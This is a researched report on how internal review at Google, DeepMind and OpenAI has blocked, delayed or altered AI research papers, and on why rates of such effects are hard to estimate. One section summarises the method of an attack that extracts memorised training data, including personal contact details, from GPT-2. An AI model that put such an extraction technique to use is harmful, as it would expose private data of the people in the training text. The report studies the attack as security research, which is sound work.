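# How often internal review blocks, delays or alters AI papers: the evidence

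## What can internal review do to an AI paper, and how is its effect counted?

In pre-publication review, an organisation has people other than a paper's authors check it before it can be released. AI companies review papers by their own scientists, who publish at the same conferences as university researchers. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told employees in an email that the company requires this review for every paper staff submit externally. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes his email in full.

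Internal review is separate from peer review, in which a conference asks outside scientists whether the work is sound and new. Internal reviewers work for the authors' employer, and they can stop a paper that outside scientists would accept. How often they do so matters because AI companies produce so much of the literature. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) cites an analysis of the previous year's papers in which Google was the largest contributor to AI research conferences. No AI company appears to publish how many papers it refuses, delays or changes, and readers cannot work this out from the published papers.

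### From draft to release

One paper's review is documented almost week by week. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the risks of ever larger language models, systems that learn to predict words from vast amounts of text. Five of its seven original authors worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team. Bender (2022) gives most of the dates in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a later talk.

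Review can begin before a draft exists. Gebru told Google's public relations and policy staff about the idea before writing began, according to the email from Gebru that Platformer printed. That same year Google had introduced sensitive-topics review, an extra round of checks for papers on listed subjects. Its internal pages asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up such a subject, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). (Reuters could not establish whether this particular paper went through the extra round.)

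The paper then received the ordinary approvals from a subject-matter expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, in September 2020. Close to 30 colleagues assessed it before it entered PubApprove, Google's approval process. VentureBeat took this sequence of events from a letter by Google employees who sided with Gebru.

A manager can judge whether work is ready. Other questions need specialists:

- Lawyers look for statements that could expose the company to a claim.
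- Policy staff consider how regulators might read the paper.
- Communications staff think about headlines.
- Security staff look for details that would help an intruder.
- Hazard review asks whether the content could help someone cause harm.

Few papers need all of this, so a company may sort them first. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported, in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, that in February 2021 Google was trying out a questionnaire to assess projects for risk, and that Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Code can have a separate approval process. Under *Getting Approval*, Google's public page on releasing software, certain teams need licensing and patent approval before they may stage code in private repositories.

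A paper that misses a conference deadline waits for the next conference, so a review that runs a week late can delay it by months. The deadline for the *Stochastic Parrots* paper was October 7. Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks for review and that the authors gave a day's notice. The employees answered with internal data showing that most reviews and approvals happened just before the deadline and 41 percent after it, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. The order of events is slightly uncertain, because Vice reports that the paper entered internal review on October 7 and was approved a day later, while Bender says it was cleared before submission.

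In late November, after the paper had been approved and submitted to the conference, Google told the authors to retract it or remove the names of Google employees. The conference accepted the paper on December 22. When the final version was due on January 22, 2021, Google still did not allow its employees' names on it. A count of outcomes therefore has to record what finally happened to a paper, since the first decision may change.

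Many AI papers also appear as preprints, versions that authors post publicly without waiting for a conference. The employer's permission may be the only approval a preprint needs.

### Five reasons to intervene

The first reason to object to a paper is dangerous content. Unlike the other reasons, it can apply even when the objector has no commercial stake. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that organisations and researchers doing high-risk work submit their results to a verification authority before publication, perhaps with automated classifiers to speed up the check. The proposal has precedents in US law. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications that bear on national security.

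Protecting trade secrets is the most routine reason for internal review. Current and former Google employees told Reuters that the company's standard review checks for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets. Contracts with outside researchers can include similar protections. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reproduces one such agreement, with limits on review that few companies make so plain to outsiders. The researcher must give the company a copy of any planned publication at least thirty days ahead. During that time, the company may require the researcher to delete the company's confidential information, and it may ask for up to thirty more days to file patents. But it must let the researcher publish enough about the data for the results to be complete and accurate.

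Legal exposure covers what a paper might admit or allege, such as a breach of copyright or privacy law. Reputation covers how the company looks. In 2020 a senior Google manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, according to correspondence read to Reuters. The remaining reason is scientific quality. Dean gave this reason for refusing the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, saying it ignored too much relevant research, including later work on more efficient models.

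In practice these reasons overlap. Dean also said that gaps in the paper kept Google from "being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it", as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press, which is a judgement about both the paper's quality and the company's name. Lawyers' edits can also be hard to classify. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of a 2020 paper on how language models leak their training data, told colleagues that Google's lawyers had made the authors' worries sound nicer. Google replied that it had edited thoroughly because some legal terms were inaccurate. The same edit could have corrected a legal term and made a worry sound nicer.

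What a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Outside evaluators, organisations that test a company's AI models and report on them, encounter this overlap often enough that it leads to arguments and redactions (removals of specific content from an otherwise published document). An accurate tally of reasons would therefore let one request count under several headings, and would record the reason the company gave separately from the reason the authors suspected.

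### Six outcomes, and the traces they leave

| Outcome | Meaning | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared unchanged | Reviewers let the paper go as the authors wrote it | Nothing that sets it apart from an altered paper |
| Altered | The text, data, code, author list or affiliations changed because of review | Usually nothing, unless an earlier draft surfaces |
| Delayed | Because of review, the paper appeared later than its authors were ready to release it | The release date, but seldom the date the authors were ready |
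| Blocked | The organisation refused permission to publish | Nothing, unless someone speaks or the paper appears without the organisation's name |
| Published without the company's name | The paper came out with the affiliation or the employees' names missing | Sometimes a gap or an oddity in the author list |
| Abandoned by the authors | The authors gave the paper up in the face of objections, or in expectation of them | Nothing |

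A paper can fall into more than one row. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper counts as blocked, because Google refused permission, and also as published without the company's name. The published version lists four authors, down from seven, and one appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an unusually visible trace of internal review. The name stands in for Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, who said through an attorney that the company ordered her real name removed, according to Dastin and Dave.

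The cause of a trace may be unclear. The recommendation-systems paper also came out without credit to its Google researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

Delay is harder to see, partly because a standing rule can impose it. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, introduced a six-month embargo, a fixed wait before publication, for "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). A reader of such a paper cannot tell whether it was held for six months or published without delay.

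The last row of the table is one form of deterrence, in which researchers drop, soften or never begin work because they expect reviewers to object. Approval systems don't record papers that were never submitted. Deterrence can even make a strict review look mild, because researchers who have learned what reviewers dislike will submit drafts that need no changes.

### From cases to rates

Calculating the rate of an outcome requires the number of papers with that outcome and the number that entered review. In 2020, Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dean said that Google's researchers had more than 1,000 projects in a year, including more than 200 papers on developing AI responsibly. Dividing three by these totals gives 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent, but neither is the rate of alteration, because three is a minimum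 and neither total is given as the number of papers that entered review.

The "at least three" are the cases that reporters found, so the true numerator may be much larger. The 1,000 are projects, and the 200 are papers that Google's researchers published, which excludes any that the company blocked. The right denominator is the number of papers that entered sensitive-topics review that year.

The rate of objections also depends on which papers are counted. If most papers need no extra vetting, as Johnson expected, a company could object to half of the papers it examines closely and still accurately report a low rate for its papers as a whole. The 41 percent in the employees' letter is limited in a different way, because it measures when reviews and approvals happened, not what reviewers decided.

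Alterations need to be graded by severity too, because a count that treats a corrected citation the same as a deleted result is close to useless. The changes to Carlini's paper varied widely in severity. By Carlini's account, the lawyers had "concerns" changed to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and they also required the authors to remove references to Google technology and delete the finding that the AI leaked copyrighted content.

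A workable scale would start with corrections that leave the argument intact, such as an added reference or a more exact legal term, followed by changes of tone. Next would come cuts that remove something a reader could use, such as the name of the product under study, and then the loss of a finding or conclusion. Each paper's grade should reflect its most serious change, because twenty corrected citations matter less than one missing result. Some changes at the lower end improve a paper. If Google had asked for *Stochastic Parrots* to include the research that Dean found missing and then cleared it, a simple count of altered papers would still have included it.

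### What each kind of evidence can prove

Leaked documents are the strongest evidence of whether review changed a particular paper. Comparing a draft with the published version shows what changed, and the correspondence in between can show who asked for it. For the recommendation-systems paper, Reuters had a draft that mentioned YouTube and a message showing that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". Leaks are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people leak what angers them. The kind of document also matters. Carlini's email is a genuine internal record, but its description of the edits is Carlini's own account.

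Named testimony ranks next, because a named author knows the events firsthand and has a reputation to lose, and the company can respond, as Google did to Carlini. Such accounts are most useful where opponents agree. For example, Dean and Gebru gave incompatible accounts of the reasons and the procedure, but neither disputed that management had rejected the paper after it was submitted.

Anonymous testimony comes third, and its weight depends on how many people speak and how close they were to the events. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that sensitive-topics review added a round of scrutiny, which is solid evidence that the procedure existed. The Financial Times report on DeepMind drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An unnamed source's account of a single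 edit is much weaker evidence, because readers can't check the source's motive or how much the source saw.

Company statements, the fourth source, are good evidence of rules and admissions but provide little evidence of effects. Dean's email to staff acknowledged that papers "often require changes" in review and that some prove unsuitable for submission. This establishes that both outcomes were normal at Google, but the email gives no figures for either. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that the company changed its research review "to increase consistency and transparency", but does not show how the change affected papers.

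Surveys and publication counts are the weakest of the six kinds of evidence about any single paper, but they are the only two that can come close to giving a rate without the company's own records. A survey can cover work that never appeared, including work its authors abandoned, and the number of respondents provides a denominator. However, the people who answer may be the ones with a grievance, and they report what they believe the cause was. Publication counts avoid these problems of memory and motive, but they don't show why a company's output fell. Review may have become stricter, researchers may have left, or managers may have moved them to products.

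## What happened to papers under Google's sensitive-topics review in 2020?

Google's sensitive-topics review began in June 2020, according to three employees who spoke to Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin. The reporters had seen internal web pages explaining the policy but couldn't establish when Google posted them, so the date depends on the employees' memory. They also interviewed researchers involved in the work, saw one draft and learned what some authors and reviewers had written to each other. Google declined to comment. Most of what outsiders know about the policy comes from the reporters' December 2020 article and a second Reuters article from February 2021.

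### What the policy covered

The list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries. Some concerned what AI systems do to people, such as analysing faces and sentiment, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, and recommending or personalising web content. One entry covered studies of bias in Google's own services. Others were subjects almost any large company would handle carefully, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, religion, insurance, telecoms, COVID-19 and self-driving vehicles.

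Few of the topics that Dave and Dastin name obviously call for hazard review. Location data and home security might qualify, since a paper on either could help a stalker or a burglar, but religion and insurance would not. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", a much broader set of concerns than misuse.

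Because researchers consulted the legal, policy and public relations teams first, the policy could end a project before anyone had written a draft. In the case of all three altered papers in the December article, officials stepped in after the authors had written a draft. Leaks will tend to reveal cases like these, because if a policy adviser talks a researcher out of a study, there is no draft for a reporter to compare with a later version.

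Dave and Dastin also don't trace the three papers through the new procedure. They report the policy and the three requests together, but some of the requests may have come from Google's ordinary review. Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, the co-lead of the ethical AI team, told them that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Mitchell herself said there would be a serious problem of censorship if Google refused publication on grounds that good peer review would not support.

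### The recommender-system paper

In the summer of 2020, a senior Google manager reviewed a paper that was close to publication. It was about recommender systems, the software that services such as Google's YouTube use to choose which videos or posts to show each user. The manager asked the authors for a "positive tone" but added that this "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges".

Dave and Dastin quote matching passages from the draft and the published version of *What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values*. In the draft, the authors reported "concerns" that the technology could promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and could lead to "political polarization". In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity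 of content".

The published phrase turns three of the draft's harms into roughly matching benefits and omits polarization. This changed the substance as well as the tone, because the draft warned that recommender systems may mislead people and treat them unfairly, while the published phrase credits the same systems with the opposite effects. Both claims can be true, depending on how well a system is designed, and a paper on aligning such systems with human values has reason to make the hopeful one. The quotations are also fragments, and the paper may discuss the harms elsewhere. Even so, the change replaced a warning that could have been useful to readers.

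It is less clear who chose the new wording. In the correspondence, a manager asks for a positive tone and an author reports back that the team had removed all references to Google products, but nobody in the quoted messages orders the reversal. The authors may have gone further than the manager wanted, in which case part of this change would be a case of deterrence, and a company's own log of requested edits would not include it.

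Because the published paper omits credit to its Google researchers, anyone who counts Google's papers by affiliation will not count this one.

### The translation paper

The evidence for the next case is much thinner. A single unnamed source told Dave and Dastin that a December 2020 paper on understanding a foreign language softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked for the change. The published version says that Google Translate was used and, in a separate sentence, that part of the method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

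The article doesn't name the paper, but the quoted phrase appears in *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the same month that presents a set of tests of how well AI systems handle Persian. Three of its 25 authors worked at Google. To build one of the tests, the team ran English sentence pairs through Google Translate and had experts review the output. The phrase is in the sentence about the experts. *ParsiNLU* is therefore probably the paper, though this inference rests on a five-word match.

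If this is the right paper, separating Google Translate's name from the word "inaccurate" changed the tone but not the finding. In the July 2021 version, Khashabi and colleagues report that annotators corrected about 66.4 percent of the translated documents in one task and 65.6 percent in another. Some of those corrections may have been trivial, but the figures still make clear that Google Translate did not do the job unaided.

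*ParsiNLU*, an otherwise routine language benchmark, also shows how widely Google's list of topics could reach. The team took translation tests from the Quran and the Bible, and one of its sample questions is which Iranian cities are in the "white zones" for coronavirus. Iran, religion and COVID-19 were all on the list.

### "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models"

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), reports an attack that tests whether a language model will reproduce passages from its training text. Four of its twelve authors worked at Google. They chose GPT-2 as the target because OpenAI had trained it on public web pages, so anything they recovered would already be public.

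The researchers had GPT-2 generate many passages and ranked them by how much more probable each was under GPT-2 than a separate reference model would suggest. An abnormally high ratio between the two probabilities is a sign of memorised text. They combined three ways of generating passages with six ways of ranking them, and took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. More than 600 of these 1,800 candidates were word-for-word copies of training data, which GPT-2's creators helped to confirm. In the best combination, 67 percent were copies. Some passages contained a real person's name, address and phone number. Larger models leaked more training data than smaller ones.

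GPT-2 was built outside Google, but Google was training similar models on similar text, so a result about memorised material had legal implications for Google too. Dave and Dastin reported that the researchers recovered material including a page from a Harry Potter novel. They also cited a person familiar with the matter, who said a draft described how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. After the company's reviews, the authors removed the discussion of legal risks and Google published the paper. Researchers and reviewers had more than 100 email exchanges, and one employee called the process a "long-haul".

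Reuters reported details of the edits in February 2021, in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*. On February 8, Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He wrote that it was "very much Big Brother stepping in" when a lawyer made academics replace "concern" or "worrying" with something nicer.

The paper's authors revised it in June 2021, and that version can be set against Carlini's list.

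| Change the lawyers required, according to Carlini | Wording in the June 2021 version |
|---|---|
| "Concerns" became "considerations" | Both appear: the authors discuss "ethical concerns" under the heading "Ethical Considerations" |
| "Dangers" became "risks" | Both ideas appear: a heading promises "Risks", and the text calls extraction attacks "more dangerous" than a vaguer kind of attack |
| The word "sensitive" had to go | The authors describe their "most obviously-sensitive attack" |
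| References to Google technology had to go | The authors name Gmail's autocomplete and T5, a Google language model |
| The finding that AI leaked copyrighted content had to go | The abstract lists contact details, chat logs, code and identifiers, and doesn't mention copyright |

Carlini's list also included the word "breach". The abstract of the June version has "Worryingly", which is close to the word he complained about losing, so the list doesn't describe the paper as it stood in the summer of 2021. The authors may have restored their wording once the dispute was public, or the lawyers may have objected only to certain uses of these words and left others in place. A comparison with the text of December 2020 would distinguish between the two explanations.

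Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and told Reuters that it had no issue with the topics. It said the lawyers were correcting misused legal terms, which explains some of the listed edits well. Many privacy laws require companies to report a "breach", and "sensitive" is a legal term for data on matters such as health or religion. But "concerns" and "dangers" are ordinary words, and deleting a product's name doesn't correct any terminology. A lawyer could still have had a legal reason for those edits, since someone suing Google could quote its own scientists on the dangers of its technology. In that case, though, the lawyers would have been changing the paper's tone to reduce legal risk.

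The two Reuters articles differ on how much was lost. In December, the source described the removal of legal risks, meaning an argument about what the result implied under copyright and privacy law. According to Carlini's email, the lawyers required the deletion of the finding itself. Other people can still supply a missing legal argument, and lawyers may do it better than computer scientists, but they need the finding to do so. In both accounts, the paper kept its main result, that an outsider can extract private details from a large model.

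### The *Stochastic Parrots* case

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is the only publicly known paper that the sensitive-topics review may have blocked, but the reporters couldn't establish whether it went through that review. The review's other known effects were all alterations to papers.

**September to mid-November.** Gebru's manager and a subject-matter expert had approved the paper, and the authors had submitted it to a conference. According to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, encouraged Gebru in a glowing annual review in October to work on making language software consistent with the company's AI principles, and she told him about the paper in her reply. In the email that Platformer printed, Gebru wrote that the public relations and policy staff had known about the paper for two months and had sent only requests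 for updates.

The week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Brain, called Gebru to a video meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues from it by November 27. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. This account and most of the dates that follow come from Simonite (2021), *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

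On November 26, Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, read her a document listing the paper's supposed flaws. Kacholia had told him not to send it. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document proposed no specific edits. Its unnamed writers complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they said Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply the next day, asking how the authors might revise the paper.

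On November 30, Kacholia asked for confirmation that the authors would withdraw the paper or remove Google's name. On December 1, Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google explained who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. She said she would otherwise leave after a transition. On December 2, Kacholia refused and ended her employment immediately. Google calls this a resignation, and Gebru calls it a dismissal.

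On December 3, Dean emailed the staff the company's reasons. He wrote that he and Kacholia had made the decision after a review by a "cross functional team". He objected that the paper omitted research on efficiency and raised the problem of bias without accounting for recent work on reducing it.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* found 128 references in the draft, including several to work on smaller and cheaper models and on measuring bias, which the authors judged insufficient. Bender said she was very open to adding others. In February 2021, Reuters heard Dean make a more specific complaint at a staff meeting, that the paper used figures that were wrong by nearly a hundredfold when better ones existed. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper, which doesn't settle whether the figures were right.

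Even if Dean was right about the number, authors can correct a figure and add references in a few days, and the final version was not due until late January. Yet Google's managers gave the authors no written feedback and no chance to revise, according to the employees' letter that VentureBeat quotes. Kacholia's alternative, removing the Google names, is also hard to explain on grounds of quality. It would have left every error in print and changed only whose reputation was affected, though a company may reasonably decline to put its name to work it considers wrong.

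Dean's standard may also have been unusual for Google. He wrote that the company aimed to rival peer-reviewed journals in rigour. MIT Technology Review reported that Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, answered publicly that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. That is one person's experience, but it fits the description of ordinary review as a check for things like trade secrets.

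Accounts of Gebru's conditions differ in detail, but in all of them she wanted to know who had judged the paper. According to Dean's email, she demanded the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and the exact feedback. Her team's letter, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*, lists openness about who had called for the retraction, a series of meetings with the ethical AI team, and an understanding of what research Google would find acceptable.

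The paper went online in January without Google's affiliation. Google suspended Mitchell on January 20 and fired her on February 19, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Bender had warned in December of "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research. If she was right, other researchers at Google then decided against writing some papers, and the emails and drafts would contain no record of those.

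Dean wrote in his email that Google had approved "dozens" of papers by Gebru or the other Google authors. This suggests that the company approved most of the group's known work and rarely refused a paper, but Dean didn't say how many other papers Google had turned down or how heavily reviewers had edited the ones they approved.

### The employees' timing figures

On December 7, members of Gebru's team responded to Dean's complaint about the authors' short notice with the only internal review statistics to emerge from the affair. According to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public with their side* (2020), the vast majority of approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. Both claims can't be right, because 41 percent after the deadline leaves at most 59 percent before it. Vice reported that "most" approvals came right before the deadline, which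 is compatible with the 41 percent figure.

The Verge's only detail about the method is that the team collected the data, and Vice adds that the data came from internal reviews and approvals. Neither says how many papers were counted, what period they covered, or whether the sample included the whole research division. The 41 percent figure could be seven late approvals out of 17 or 697 out of 1,700.

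The figure is evidence against Dean on one point. If roughly 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline, Google was not enforcing two weeks' notice as a condition of approval, and lateness alone did not set this paper apart. The team wrote that there was "no hard requirement" for such notice. It also charged that Google applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". Testing that charge would require comparing how Google treated late papers by different authors, and the published percentages aren't broken down by author.

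The figure is also weak evidence about outcomes because it covers only approved papers. Papers that Google refused have no approval date. The figure does suggest that many authors submitted to conferences while internal review was still open, since they would otherwise have missed the deadline. Google's reviewers could no longer prevent those submissions, but they could ask for changes to the final version or order a withdrawal, as they did with *Stochastic Parrots*.

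### Three papers out of how many?

Reporters found at least three altered papers. Dividing three by Dean's totals, more than 1,000 projects and more than 200 papers on responsible AI, gives 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent. Neither figure is the rate of alteration, or even a minimum for it. A minimum rate would require an upper limit on the number of papers reviewed, and Dean's "more than 1,000" is a lower limit.

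A project can also produce several papers, each with its own review. Everything that Google and the reporters have published is consistent with both of the following examples, whose numbers are invented. If Google's researchers sent 2,000 papers to review that year and the reporters found every altered one, the rate was 0.15 percent, half of the supposed minimum. If 60 papers went through the sensitive-topics review between June and December and reviewers altered 12 of them, the rate for that review was 20 percent.

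Dividing by 200 introduces another error, because the three altered papers may not be among the 200. A set of Persian language tests is not an obvious example of research on responsible AI. The recommender paper would fit that description, but it was published without credit to its Google authors, so Google may not have counted it.

The periods don't match either. Dean's totals cover a year, but the policy was only about six months old when the article appeared. If projects were spread evenly over the year, about 500 fell within those six months, and this change in period alone doubles the first quotient to 0.6 percent.

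In 2020, reviewers asked for gentler treatment of Google's technology in at least three papers, and managers refused permission for at least one more. Outsiders know of these cases because unhappy people inside the company talked about them.

### What Google changed in 2021

Google's research executives discussed the review at a staff meeting in February 2021. Reuters heard a recording, and two sources confirmed its content. Dean told staff that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who joined the company in September 2020, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

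Dean's admission also gives reason to doubt any figures for 2020, including Google's own. If researchers were unsure which papers the rules covered, some papers on listed topics probably skipped the extra review while others went through it needlessly. A log of reviewed papers would then be an imperfect record of the papers the rules covered.

The main practical change was the risk questionnaire, which Google planned to introduce everywhere by the end of June. The company also put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of ten teams working on issues such as racial bias in algorithms and technology for people with disabilities. Croak told the meeting that the ethics researchers' concerns would take time to address.

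The 2020 evidence lacks a list of everything that entered the process and the reasons some of it was sent further. A questionnaire for each project could have supplied both. The executives on the recording promised clearer rules, but Reuters reports no promise to publish counts. Maggie Johnson told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting, but this was a loose forecast about a system still being tested. It would hold if anywhere from 0 to 499 of 1,000 papers went through the additional checks.

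## What has been reported at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta since then?

In 2020, Google's managers worried mainly about how a paper would make the company look. In 2025, its researchers also described a fear that papers would help competitors. In 2017, eight Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI had built its GPT models on it. When ChatGPT came out, Google declared a "code red" and reorganised its AI work, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. In April 2023, it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group.

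Researchers at OpenAI and Meta have since complained about review too. In 2020, reporters had a draft and correspondence, but the later evidence is mostly testimony, and only a few of the people who testified gave their names.

### Google DeepMind

On March 5, 2025, Nicholas Carlini, who had attacked the lawyers' edits in 2021, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for its rival Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed it only because of "my willingness to just force my way through". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised the managers he dealt with day to day. He wrote that the leaders did not share his beliefs that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientists should write papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

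Carlini names no paper that DeepMind blocked, delayed or altered. He had given colleagues a longer account and saw no compelling public interest in publishing the specifics. But he explains why an outsider counting his papers would have seen no sign of trouble: "it might look like I've been publishing just fine".

Carlini's account also suggests that the rules affected some researchers more than others. He had a job waiting at Anthropic and potential funders for his own nonprofit, and he called his freedom to leave a huge privilege. A researcher with those options can push a paper past objections, while someone in a first job may drop it.

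The Financial Times published a broader account four weeks later, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions three who had left. The seven are anonymous, so Carlini could be one of them, and his statement may not independently confirm theirs.

DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers may not be uniform. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that, according to researchers, management sometimes held papers for *up to* six months, which would leave the length to someone's discretion. An outsider could calculate the total delay from the number of strategic papers if every wait were six months, but would also need the length of each wait if six months is the maximum.

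A fixed embargo would also be easy to miss in publication counts. Suppose a laboratory finishes 400 papers a year at a steady pace and starts holding a quarter of them for six months. In the first year it publishes only 350, because 50 are held into the next year. From the second year on it publishes 400 a year again, the same as before the embargo, although 100 of those papers come out six months late.

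DeepMind's researchers also need several people's approval before they publish, according to Investing.com. Extra approvals can increase refusals even if no single reviewer is strict. If three reviewers each approve 95 percent of papers and decide independently, only about 86 percent of papers pass. Reviewers probably object to many of the same papers, so the actual share would be higher. Each approval also takes time, and authors who need several may give up before anyone refuses.

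The scientists' more serious allegation was that DeepMind had refused to publish some papers at all. According to ITdaily, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of language models, and comparisons in which Gemini did worse than a competitor. In *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the same report, Berkowitz mentions a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4.

Protecting technical details about Gemini is ordinary trade secrecy, which the company's standard review already covered in 2020. Refusing to publish an unfavourable comparison is different, because a test score reveals little about how a model works but helps customers and other researchers decide which model to trust. It's unclear whether these refusals were permanent. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* describes results showing weaker performance by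 Google's models as "held back", which could mean either delayed or blocked permanently.

The scientists said DeepMind also blocked work on the vulnerabilities of OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to ITdaily, the company wanted to avoid appearing "hostile". If this is true, and Google also suppressed unfavourable results about its own models, the published literature would contain too few unfavourable results about either company's models. Readers would then probably think both companies' models were safer or more capable than DeepMind's researchers had found.

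DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed and said that it still shared a lot of research, according to ITdaily. The stricter rules are therefore not in dispute. Berkowitz summarises DeepMind's answer about the ChatGPT work as an appeal to responsible disclosure, which means telling a system's maker about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing.

Responsible disclosure is a good reason to delay a paper, but it doesn't explain well why one would never be published. An outsider could test DeepMind's answer by checking whether the ChatGPT work was published after OpenAI had time to fix the flaws. They would need a title or an author's name to do this, and the scientists' accounts include neither.

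DeepMind also said that its policy would give researchers clarity early on. This would spare them months of work on papers the company was going to refuse. Like Google's advance consultations in 2020, the policy would also shift refusals to before a paper is drafted, so fewer papers would count as blocked.

Márquez reports that one current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. This is a guess, but it gives any researcher who shares it little reason to write up a similar discovery. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the AI company Iris.ai, made a similar prediction to The Next Web about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. Abildgaard had no inside knowledge, however, and a protein model may fall outside an embargo on strategic papers about generative AI.

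ITdaily reports that some scientists left DeepMind because of limits on publishing. Such departures lower the number of refusals, as deterrence does, because the people most likely to submit contentious papers are gone. ITdaily also reports that teams working on Gemini products have better access to resources than research teams, which could also reduce the number of papers.

Staff also have reasons to stay anonymous. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* reports that in November 2026 DeepMind employees were still contesting contract clauses that restrict criticism for life, though Google says it doesn't apply them to former employees.

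### OpenAI

The complaints at OpenAI come from people who studied AI's effects on society, and are more about the company's public position than its trade secrets.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also described an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings" over what was appropriate to publish.

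He alleged deterrence and gave a mechanism for it, but no example. He had also become a public critic of OpenAI, so his interpretation should be treated with caution. But he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, so he could speak more freely than many who left. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial. That reply addresses a charge of recklessness, but not the question of who decides what researchers may publish.

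Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. If the number of papers fell in proportion to staff, OpenAI's output on the subject would drop by nearly half even with no change in review. A drop in the paper count would therefore not be enough to show that review was responsible. The two explanations may also overlap, because the chilling effect may have caused some of the departures.

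Miles Brundage left two months after that interview. He had spent six years at the company, at one point as head of policy research. He had helped write several versions of its publication policies and had also been subject to them as an author.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He hadn't always agreed with the company's stance on publication review. He thought it reasonable for companies to impose some limits, "but for me the constraints have become too much".

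Other writers described this more harshly than Brundage did. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what Brundage could say in published research. A freelance journalist concluded in the Obsolete Newsletter that the company was policing his publications too harshly. Brundage himself wrote about which topics he could publish on and didn't mention anyone changing his sentences. He gave other reasons for leaving, including a lack of time for research and a wish to be less biased, and said it was hard to rank them.

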